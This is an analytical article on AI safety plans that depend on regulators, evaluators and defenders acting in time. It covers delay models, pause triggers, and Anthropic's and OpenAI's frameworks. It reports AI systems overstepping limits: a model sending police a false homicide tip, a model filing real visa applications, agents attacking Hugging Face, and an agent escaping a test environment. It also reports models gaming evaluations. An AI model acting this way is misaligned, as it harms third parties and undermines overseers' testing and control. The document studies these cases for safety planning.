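# AI safety plans that depend on other actors acting in time

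## What it means for a safety plan to depend on others

AI safety plans set out how a company or government means to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, such as help with building a biological weapon or an automated attack on a hospital network. Much of the planning falls to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They can test a model, restrict who uses it, or decline to release it, but they cannot repair other people's software, make a competitor stop, or write the law. Many plans depend on someone else doing one of these things soon enough.

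In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 1 March and finds that it can break into the kind of software that runs water-treatment plants. The company intends to release the model on 30 April. Its safety plan requires staff to inform the national regulator and follow any advice it gives, so they write the next day. The regulator has a small team, the letter reaches an official who is unsure whose job it is, and by late April nobody has replied. The plan has no instructions for this situation. The product team notes that no one has objected, and the company releases the model on schedule, having followed its plan throughout.

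The regulator's answer was an external dependency, meaning a step in a safety plan that only an actor outside the planner's control can take. The developer could write the letter and hold the model back on its own, but only the regulator could provide the regulator's advice.

The critical window is the time between the start of a danger and the last moment at which the planned response can still prevent the harm. When it closes depends on the response. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) on 30 April, the window for withholding the model closes that day, because nobody can recall weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can still switch it off in May, and the window stays open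 until the first serious misuse. The start of the window is easier to get wrong, because the danger may begin weeks before a test reveals it.

### The do-nothing test

You can test whether a plan depends on another actor by supposing that the actor does nothing for 30, 90, and 180 days, and working out whether the plan would still prevent the harm in each case. This requires knowing the plan's default, which is what happens under the plan if that actor does nothing.

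In the invented case, the developer releases the model by default if the regulator does not reply. After 30 days of silence, the model has not been released and no harm has followed. After 90 days, it has been on sale for a month and the plan has failed. If one sentence of the plan were changed so that release required a written reply, the plan would prevent the harm even after 90 or 180 days of silence, provided nobody stole the model in the meantime. The silence would then harm the developer, through lost sales, instead of the public.

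The three periods are somewhat arbitrary, but there are reasons for the shortest and the longest. The US government's current voluntary scheme provides for access to an unreleased model for at most 30 days. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability for 180 days may find that someone else has released it in the meantime. In late 2025, models with freely downloadable weights trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

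A plan depends on another actor if that actor's inaction would let the harm through. Every developer relies on others, including the electricity company and the police, but most such reliance doesn't count under this test. If the electricity company does nothing, for example, the model is off. The planner has to name the harm before the test can be applied, so it can't be applied to a plan "to ensure safety". The test is also only a minimum, because it covers inaction but not error. An evaluator who wrongly clears a dangerous model may do more damage than one who never replies.

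### Useful help, necessary help and help with a deadline

People often describe a plan as "relying on" outsiders when they mean quite different things by it.

Some safety plans benefit from other actors' help but don't depend on it. Suppose a developer won't release a model to the public until the developer's safeguards have passed its own tests, and it also invites a government institute to attack those safeguards. If the institute never does, the developer will probably miss some flaws that outsiders would have caught, but the safeguards and the rule against releasing the model without them will still be in place.

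Other plans need help, but not by any particular time. For example, a developer might decide to keep a model on secured machines until an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. The developer cannot release the model to customers without that confirmation, but waiting six months for it leaves the public no less protected than waiting one month.

A safety plan depends on others acting by a deadline when the danger will grow or arrive whether or not they are ready. Suppose a developer's model has found serious flaws in widely used server software, and the developer expects other companies' models to find the same flaws within about four months. The developer tells the software's maintainers and keeps its own model private, which only gives others time to fix the flaws. Unless the maintainers release repairs and operators install them within those four months, attackers can get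 in despite the developer's restraint.

A plan can end up in this last condition even if nobody changes it. The developer waiting for its evaluator has no deadline only as long as its storage is secure, its investors tolerate the wait and no competitor releases an equivalent model. If any of these stops being true, the evaluator must finish by a certain date for the plan to work. This is a reason to repeat the test when circumstances change and to run it separately for each outside actor. The test does not measure how several delays combine, which has to be calculated separately.

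### What developers can do for themselves

Outsiders cannot respond to a danger until somebody detects it, which is normally the developer's job. The main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. To look for dangerous skills, evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, and compare its scores with a threshold for concern. In red-teaming, which is less standardised, people act as attackers and adapt their methods to the system they are testing.

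Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. They add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. If a plan has a deadline, a late discovery uses up part of the critical window before anyone outside the company has heard of the problem.

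A developer's frontier safety framework is its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. None of the 12 is Chinese, although 17 Chinese firms have signed separate pledges through an industry alliance. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

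Many of the responses in these documents are if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a given capability, and to delay if they are not ready. Under Meta's framework as it stood at the end of 2025, the company would not release a model that it rated a "high" risk, and would stop developing one that it rated "critical". No outsider has to act for that to happen, so on paper the response passes the do-nothing test. There is also some evidence that companies respond this way in practice. Bengio and colleagues recorded in their 2025 update that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models that year as a precaution, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

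The wording of the frameworks is less reassuring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, so inexperience cannot fully explain the low scores.

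They found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording hardly sets a default response. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. A developer that judges a model by how much danger it adds to what rivals already offer makes its own safety plan depend on its rivals' conduct, perhaps without meaning to.

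Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, and most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

### Who can compel and who can only advise

Of all outside actors, rival developers most directly influence how long a critical window lasts. They can hold back a similar model, adopt the same safeguard or pass on a warning, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helps them share information. Developers have no authority over one another. A developer whose plan needs its competitors to pause can ask them to, or promise to pause if they do.

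In Europe, regulators can compel AI developers to act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and call for the model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act uses the verb "request" for these last measures in *Article 93*, but *Article 101* sets a fine for developers that fail to comply of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

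It is unclear how fast the Office would use these powers, and Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act. The Office can require measures against a large-scale risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Under an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission may appoint independent experts for that evaluation and seek access, including to the source code. It may also open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting anything, and its guidance describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice".

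Staffing is thin as well. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people on the eve of enforcement, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office did act quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But a request for information is a much weaker step than a recall. Developers must notify the Commission that they are building one of the most advanced models, but they need not wait for its permission to release it, so the model stays on the market unless the Commission acts.

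American states have narrower powers to compel developers. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and covers incident reporting. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. The law does not give California the power to block a model because its developer committed to too little.

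The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

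The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) includes the objection that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finalised the details in August but had not published them as of 10 September, so the public could not check what happens if the 30 days run out without a conclusion.

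The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Federal officials can evidently force a stop in some circumstances. Building a plan on this would be unwise, because the power does not come from the order, and one past intervention gives little indication of when the next would come.

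Government testing institutes evaluate AI models but do not regulate them. The UK AI Security Institute studies and tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them, and it cannot forbid a release. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes a typical product, DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the centre to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models.

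Such work can inform a decision, but someone else has to make it. CAISSI's ability even to advise is doubtful at present. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

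Private evaluators have even less formal authority. METR, a non-profit research group that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, can examine what a developer agrees to show it and give an opinion. Its influence comes from its reputation and the weight the developer has agreed to give its findings. METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model before the evaluation is finished.

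A plan needs repair work from defenders, rather than the orders or opinions it needs from the other actors. Defenders include the maintainers of software and the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities. Executive Order 14409 provides for binding directives to protect the computers of civilian federal agencies, so the government can compel those agencies to act. For everyone else, it establishes a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, with industry taking part voluntarily. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for better security tools. A rural hospital may have a repair but be unable for several weeks to take its systems offline to install it, and neither the developer nor the clearinghouse can install it for the hospital.

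## How delays add up

A safety plan can fail even if every outside actor responds and none is particularly slow. A response usually has to pass from one party to the next, and each party uses up part of the same critical window.

A full response runs through six points. The event occurs, someone detects it, someone recognises what it is, someone tells the party that can act, that party decides what to do, and somebody carries out the decision. The gaps between these points are the delays in detection, recognition, notification, decision and execution. Detection and recognition can be days apart: an engineer might notice odd network traffic on Monday and work out only on Friday that a model was trying to copy itself. Records rarely give separate dates for the two, so it is simplest to count both as detection. The response then succeeds if

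detection + notification + decision + execution ≤ critical window

Because the window opens when the danger starts, the days before detection count in full, although nobody experiences them as a delay.

Suppose the window for acting on a danger is 30 days. A developer takes 10 days to detect the problem and 3 to notify the regulator, the regulator takes 14 to decide on a restriction, and the companies that run the affected systems take 5 to apply it. Each delay seems reasonable on its own, but they add up to 32 days. The regulator heard on day 13 and had to leave the companies 5 days, so it had only 12 days to decide. To work this out, it needed the developer to tell it when the danger began and the companies to tell it how long they needed.

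### The chance of finishing in time

Delays vary, so a planner can at best estimate the chance that a response will be in time. The simplest way is to give each step its own deadline. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being on time, and the steps are independent (one being late doesn't change the chance that another is). The probability that all four are on time is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the plan fails about one time in three. For the whole chain to have a 0.9 probability of being on time, each step would need a probability of about 0.974.

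Giving each stage its own deadline slightly understates the plan's chance of success, because a day saved at one stage can make up for a day lost at another. A better model compares the total delay with the window. Suppose each of the four stages takes 7 days on average and its length follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. About 63% of such delays end within a week, and about 5% last more than three weeks.

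The formula comes from counting finished stages. If stages finish one after another at an average rate of one every 7 days, then a window of W days has room for x = W/7 of them on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events that occur at a steady rate, gives the probabilities of exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 completions as e^(−x) multiplied by 1, x, x²/2 and x³/6. The response is late in those four cases and on time in all others, so

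P(on time) = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = W/7

The chance of finishing in time is 17% for a 15-day window, 62% for a 30-day window (where x is about 4.29), and 97% for a 60-day window. The average total is 28 days, so a planner who looked only at the average would conclude that 30 days was enough, but would miss the window 38% of the time.

Halving the window from 30 days to 15 cuts the chance of success by a factor of more than three. Halving it again, to seven and a half days, leaves a chance of about 2%. The chance falls this steeply because all four stages have to go quickly on the same occasion. When the window is very short, the probability is roughly x⁴/24, where x is the window divided by the average length of a stage, so each halving divides the probability by nearly 16. If a single actor did all the work in one stage averaging 28 days, cutting the window from 30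 days to 15 would reduce the chance only from 66% to 41%. Much of the drop therefore comes from the number of separate stages. Going from 60 days to 30 reduces the chance by only about a third, so a planner who has seen a window shrink once without much trouble may expect the same the next time.

### Very long delays and shared delays

An average is a poor guide when most delays are short and a few are very long. Suppose each of four stages independently has a 90% chance of taking 2 days and a 10% chance of taking 52. The average is 7 days per stage. In 66% of cases, all four stages go quickly and the response is complete in 8 days. In every other case it takes at least 58 days, so doubling the window from 15 days to 30 does not make the response more likely to finish in time.

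Experience may not reveal the problem either. Someone who had watched such a stage ten times would have a 35% chance of never having seen a long delay, and in that case would probably call the actor reliable. If one request in ten never gets an answer, the average delay is infinite, even though the typical delay is 2 days. How often an actor takes longer than the plan allows is therefore more useful to know than its average delay.

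Delays are also often correlated, because one crisis can overload every actor at once. A dangerous model might appear in the same week that the developer's security staff, the regulator's few technical experts and the hospitals' IT departments are all busy with an earlier attack. Correlation can make a plan more or less reliable. If four steps are each on time with probability 0.9, the plan succeeds 66% of the time when their delays are independent, but 90% of the time when the steps are always late together. With exponentially distributed delays, correlation raises the chance of success when the window is short and lowers it when the window is long.

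A crisis does more damage by making every delay longer than it was when measured in a calm period. If all four average delays double to 14 days, the chance of finishing within 30 days is 17%, the same as the chance of finishing within 15 days before. Shared delays also undermine backups. If a plan can use either of two evaluators and each is late 10% of the time, both will be late only 1% of the time if their delays are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same events delay both.

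The table gives the chance that a four-stage response finishes in time under different assumptions about the delays.

| Delay at each stage | Average total | 15-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, averaging 7 days, independent | 28 days | 17% | 62% | 97% |
| Exponential, averaging 7 days, all four equally long each time | 28 days | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| 2 days nine times in ten, otherwise 52, independent | 28 days | 66% | 66% | 95% |
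| At least 3 days, plus an exponential delay averaging 4, independent | 28 days | under 1% | 66% | over 99% |
| Exponential, averaging 14 days because of a crisis, independent | 56 days | 2% | 17% | 62% |

The first four rows have the same average delay and give nearly the same result for a 30-day window, but their results for a 15-day window are very different. A planner with little time therefore needs to know much more about the delays than their average.

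### Which way the assumptions err

Several of the model's assumptions make a plan look better than it is. An exponential delay can be almost zero, but real stages usually have a minimum length. A committee has to meet, and an operator has to test a repair before installing it. With a minimum of 3 days per stage, the chance of finishing within 15 days falls from 17% to under 1%, as the table shows. With exponential delays, a letter that has gone unanswered for three weeks is also as likely to get a reply tomorrow as one that arrived this morning, but in reality someone may well have lost the older letter.

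The model also treats every stage as finishing correctly on the first attempt. In practice, regulators send requests back for more evidence, repairs fail, and officials sometimes postpone a decision even when they have the evidence. Each of these delays adds time that the formula leaves out.

Treating the window as a known 30 days also overstates the chance of success, at least in this example. If the window is equally likely to be 15 or 45 days, its average is still 30, but the chance of success is about 53% rather than 62%, because a 15-day window lowers the chance more than a 45-day window raises it.

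Other assumptions make a plan look worse than it is. The model runs the stages in sequence, but a developer can warn a regulator while still investigating, and operators can prepare before the decision arrives. If all four stages could run at the same time, the chance of finishing would be 61% in 15 days and 95% in 30. Few responses could overlap that completely, since nobody can report a problem before detecting it. The model also counts a response that comes a day late as a total failure. That is right when the response is meant to stop the publication of an AI model's weights, which nobody can undo, but a late repair still protects every hospital that attackers have not yet reached. People may also work faster when they know there is a deadline.

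Giving every stage the same average delay can make the results look too good or too bad. If one stage accounts for nearly all of the 28 days, the results approach those for a single long delay, which are better than the basic model's when the window is short and worse when it is long.

These errors do not cancel exactly. 17% is probably too high for a plan with a short window and little overlap between stages, because minimum times matter most when time is short and because such plans are used during crises.

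### Whether AI shortens the window

Faster AI progress shortens some of the windows other actors have to respond, but not all of them. If a developer withholds a dangerous capability so that defenders can prepare, they have less time when rivals catch up faster. If the window closes only when the developer releases the model, progress elsewhere has no direct effect, though it may increase the commercial pressure to release. Windows are shortest when the harm comes directly from the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, because it can submit a form or delete a file before anyone has looked at what it is doing.

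AI can also speed up the response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which the company added during a pause in its evaluations. It checks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. For the behaviour it catches, every step up to the alert happens on one company's computers in far less than a day.

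AI is unlikely to speed up every stage equally. An automated monitor can shorten detection, and a model can help write a repair or summarise the evidence for a regulator, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can switch its systems off. Suppose AI makes detection instantaneous and leaves the other three stages at 7 days each. The chance of finishing within 30 days rises from 62% to 80%. If AI progress also halves the window to 15 days, the chance falls to 36%. To keep it at 62%, every stage would have to become twice as fast, including those that depend on committees and maintenance schedules.

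The alternative is to keep the available time from shrinking. Anthropic, in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, called it critical for alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities advance. The company gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development. Such an approach would give the slow stages more time, but rival developers would have to agree to it.

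### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Public records rarely contain enough dates to measure the stages of a real response. An incident in Philadelphia in 2026 is a partial exception. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). During an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the website contained no description. It also requested that the police contact it but left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

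Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, alerted the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another 9 to notify the police, making 81 in all. In a note in its own report, Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, which would add a day.

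The 9 days cover both recognition and notification, and the published dates do not show how long each took. Anthropic says it told the department as soon as its technical review was complete, which suggests that most of the time was spent establishing what had happened. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told the police it intended to release a report on Friday 9 October, two days after the notification.

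The decision and execution stages appear to have been short by comparison. After discovering the tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, neither of which required police action. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The police announced this by 9 October, so their part took at most two days.

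The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They said their own safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The company said it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. In its view, the model appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

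Both accounts can be true. The tip did no known harm because something sent it to spam, not because of the response. Officials have not explained what sent it there. If the tip had reached detectives, they would probably have read it long before day 81, and any time they wasted on it would already have been lost. The incident was a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so.

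The police complaint combines the delays in detection and reporting, but detection accounts for 89% of the 81 days. If Anthropic had telephoned the police within an hour of finding the tip, they would still have heard more than ten weeks after the model sent it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A duty that begins at discovery could have shortened the delay here by at most 9 or 10 days.

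Late detection also gives a fault time to recur. Hoefer describes another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The repetition suggests that nobody had noticed the first applications, or at least had not fixed the cause.

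Better monitoring might have caught the Philadelphia tip sooner, but the classifier described above probably would not have. Its stated targets are escapes and unexpected internet access, and this test was designed to use the internet. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked all of the disclosed cases in tests, although known behaviour is easier to catch than new behaviour. In the meantime, it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

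A single case cannot show how long detection usually takes, and the discovery date comes from the company itself. Any larger collection of cases would make detection look faster than it is, because it would leave out incidents that nobody has found.

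## Pause triggers

A developer can shorten the decision stage of a response by deciding in advance. A pause trigger is a condition, written down beforehand, under which the developer should stop something, such as training a model, releasing it or using it inside the company. With a good trigger, staff who find a danger only have to check whether the condition holds. Without one, they must first persuade their colleagues that stopping is worthwhile, when the drawbacks are obvious but nobody has yet seen the harm.

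A usable trigger specifies the condition, who judges whether it holds, what stops, for how long, and who permits the work to resume. A promise to "pause if a model becomes too dangerous" leaves all five open. A company could instead promise to stop training a model if the head of security judges that it has broken into three of ten simulated networks without human help. The pause would last until outside testers had tried and failed to defeat the new safeguards, and the board would have to approve the restart in writing.

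If nobody is responsible for judging whether results warrant a pause, training can continue despite alarming results. If the company hasn't specified what must stop, it can halt one small experiment and claim to have paused. A pause with no stated end lasts only as long as people stay alarmed, which may be much less time than they need to fix the problem. And if no particular person has to approve the restart, the manager whose project is most overdue will probably make that decision.

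### If-then commitments

The fullest early account of if-then commitments is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 and had been encouraging companies to adopt it. Under such a commitment, a developer has to pause only if it fails to finish the promised safeguards in time.

Karnofsky's main example of a "tripwire" is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

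Researchers can't test for the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have novices try to make and release a real weapon. They can instead give people laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may lack it too. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with the response starting when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

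Part of the appeal of pause triggers is political, because people who expect the danger next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect it. The second group thinks it is agreeing to little more than some testing. The agreement may therefore be weaker than it looks. Someone who signed because the condition seemed unlikely to be met has never really accepted what a pause would require them to give up, and will have a strong motive to doubt the test when a model fails it.

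### Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through eight versions since September 2023. The policy contained a pledge to pause release and development if safeguards fell behind capabilities, but a rewrite in February 2026 removed that pledge.

The condition was a set of capability thresholds, including one for substantial help with biological weapons. A model that crossed one needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The first version required tests every three months, which had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of the threshold. From October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who managed the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If it had, release and further scaling would stop until the same two people judged the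 safeguards ready. Anthropic had specified all five parts, but all the decision-makers worked for Anthropic.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic's methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic considered the risk from all of these lapses minimal and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing buffer is more serious because it was meant to compensate for imprecise tests.

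Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and had no need to pause because they were ready, which is how an if-then commitment should work. But eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been, but a developer that sets its own pause trigger can also change it when the condition is close to being met.

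### The same five parts at OpenAI

OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The framework has two thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk, while a "Critical" one creates an unprecedented kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction.

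An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the chief executive or a designee accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

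The length of the pause is the weakest part of the commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The company had promised to stop until it met a requirement it would write later, possibly with a model already finished. The same people who make every other decision also decide when to resume. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection.

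In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they push people to act: "allow", "encourage", "request" or "demand". They found that the framework requests tests for a small minority of known AI risks and demands no tests. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the advisory group, controls the resources for its work, and can make decisions without it. At the time of the study, the chief executive also co-led the board committee that oversees those decisions.

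The conclusion in the title follows partly from the method. A provision counts as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and no voluntary company policy could meet that standard. The findings about the chief executive are more damaging because OpenAI could have arranged things differently, for example by requiring the advisory group's consent before work on a Critical model resumed. Instead, the chief executive chooses the group's members, can overrule them, and approves the restart.

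### Whether triggers can work

The argument for pause triggers has three premises:

1. Someone can measure the danger before it does harm.
2. The people who would have to act accept the measurement.
3. They then do what they promised.

All three have to hold on the same occasion.

Measuring a model's abilities is difficult even for a developer acting in good faith. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to warn of. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking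 skills.

Defenders of triggers can reply that precise measurement is unnecessary if the response begins once a developer can no longer rule the danger out. OpenAI did something like this on 7 August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In a statement quoted on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, the company said that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and that it was tightening its controls. This is a good answer, but the worse the tests are, the more often the trigger will stop harmless models, and the less willing people will be to accept the next alarm.

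People have a poor record of accepting that a pause trigger has been met. If a group of researchers in 2020 had listed the achievements that should make the world stop and reconsider AI development, they might well have included passing a bar exam, writing working software from a description, or finding unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, models now write software routinely, and Astra has found the browser flaws. The exam and the software brought no general pause. People found the systems less alarming than they had expected and set a more demanding condition. A critic can conclude that they will do the same with any condition.

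The usual reply is that those early conditions were badly chosen. In 2020 it was reasonable to suppose that a machine able to pass the bar exam could also do most of a lawyer's work, but GPT-4 passed the exam and could not do most of that work. The concern was the broader ability that the exam was meant to indicate. A better condition would be an ability that could directly cause harm, such as breaking into protected systems without help.

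The reply is convincing about exams but much less so about browsers, where the listed skill is close to the danger itself. Anyone can also make the same reply about any condition after a model has met it. Whoever sets a condition could make it harder to explain away by stating at the outset what evidence would show that it was a bad choice.

Astra is a more encouraging case. OpenAI wrote the Critical condition in April 2025 and accepted in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had met it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to dispute the result, but conceded it within 25 days of raising the possibility. The evidence included attacks that Astra had built by combining previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

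OpenAI's next steps are harder to judge. The framework called for a halt to development until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs but let others continue if they met its strictest security requirements. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. A sympathetic reader would say that OpenAI worked out the missing standard as it went along and applied it, while a less sympathetic one would say that it replaced the promised halt with a slowdown. The framework can't be used to decide between these readings because OpenAI had left the standard blank.

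### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in 2026, which the press mostly described as two pauses. The stops mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stops. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

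| What stopped | When it began | When it ended | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack | Gradually, as staff checked each task | The attack |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Late July | After two weeks | The attack |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August | The attack and early evidence about Astra |
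| Training and internal use of the most capable models | About 20 September | 1 October | An agent's escape from a test environment |

News reports seem to disagree about the first pause. On 18 August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that OpenAI "has paused" frontier training, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's announcement that it "is pausing" some work. But Kahn dates a two-week pause to late July. The reports fit together if the two-week pause and the delay to the largest run are separate. A two-week pause that began in late July would have ended by mid-August, before OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August. The largest run was still on hold that day, so the present tense was accurate for that run. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* distinguished between the two.

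The first pause, which was two weeks long, had already begun when OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. This suggests that the capability threshold did not trigger the pause. The assessment did give OpenAI a reason to hold some work back for longer and to monitor Astra more closely. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

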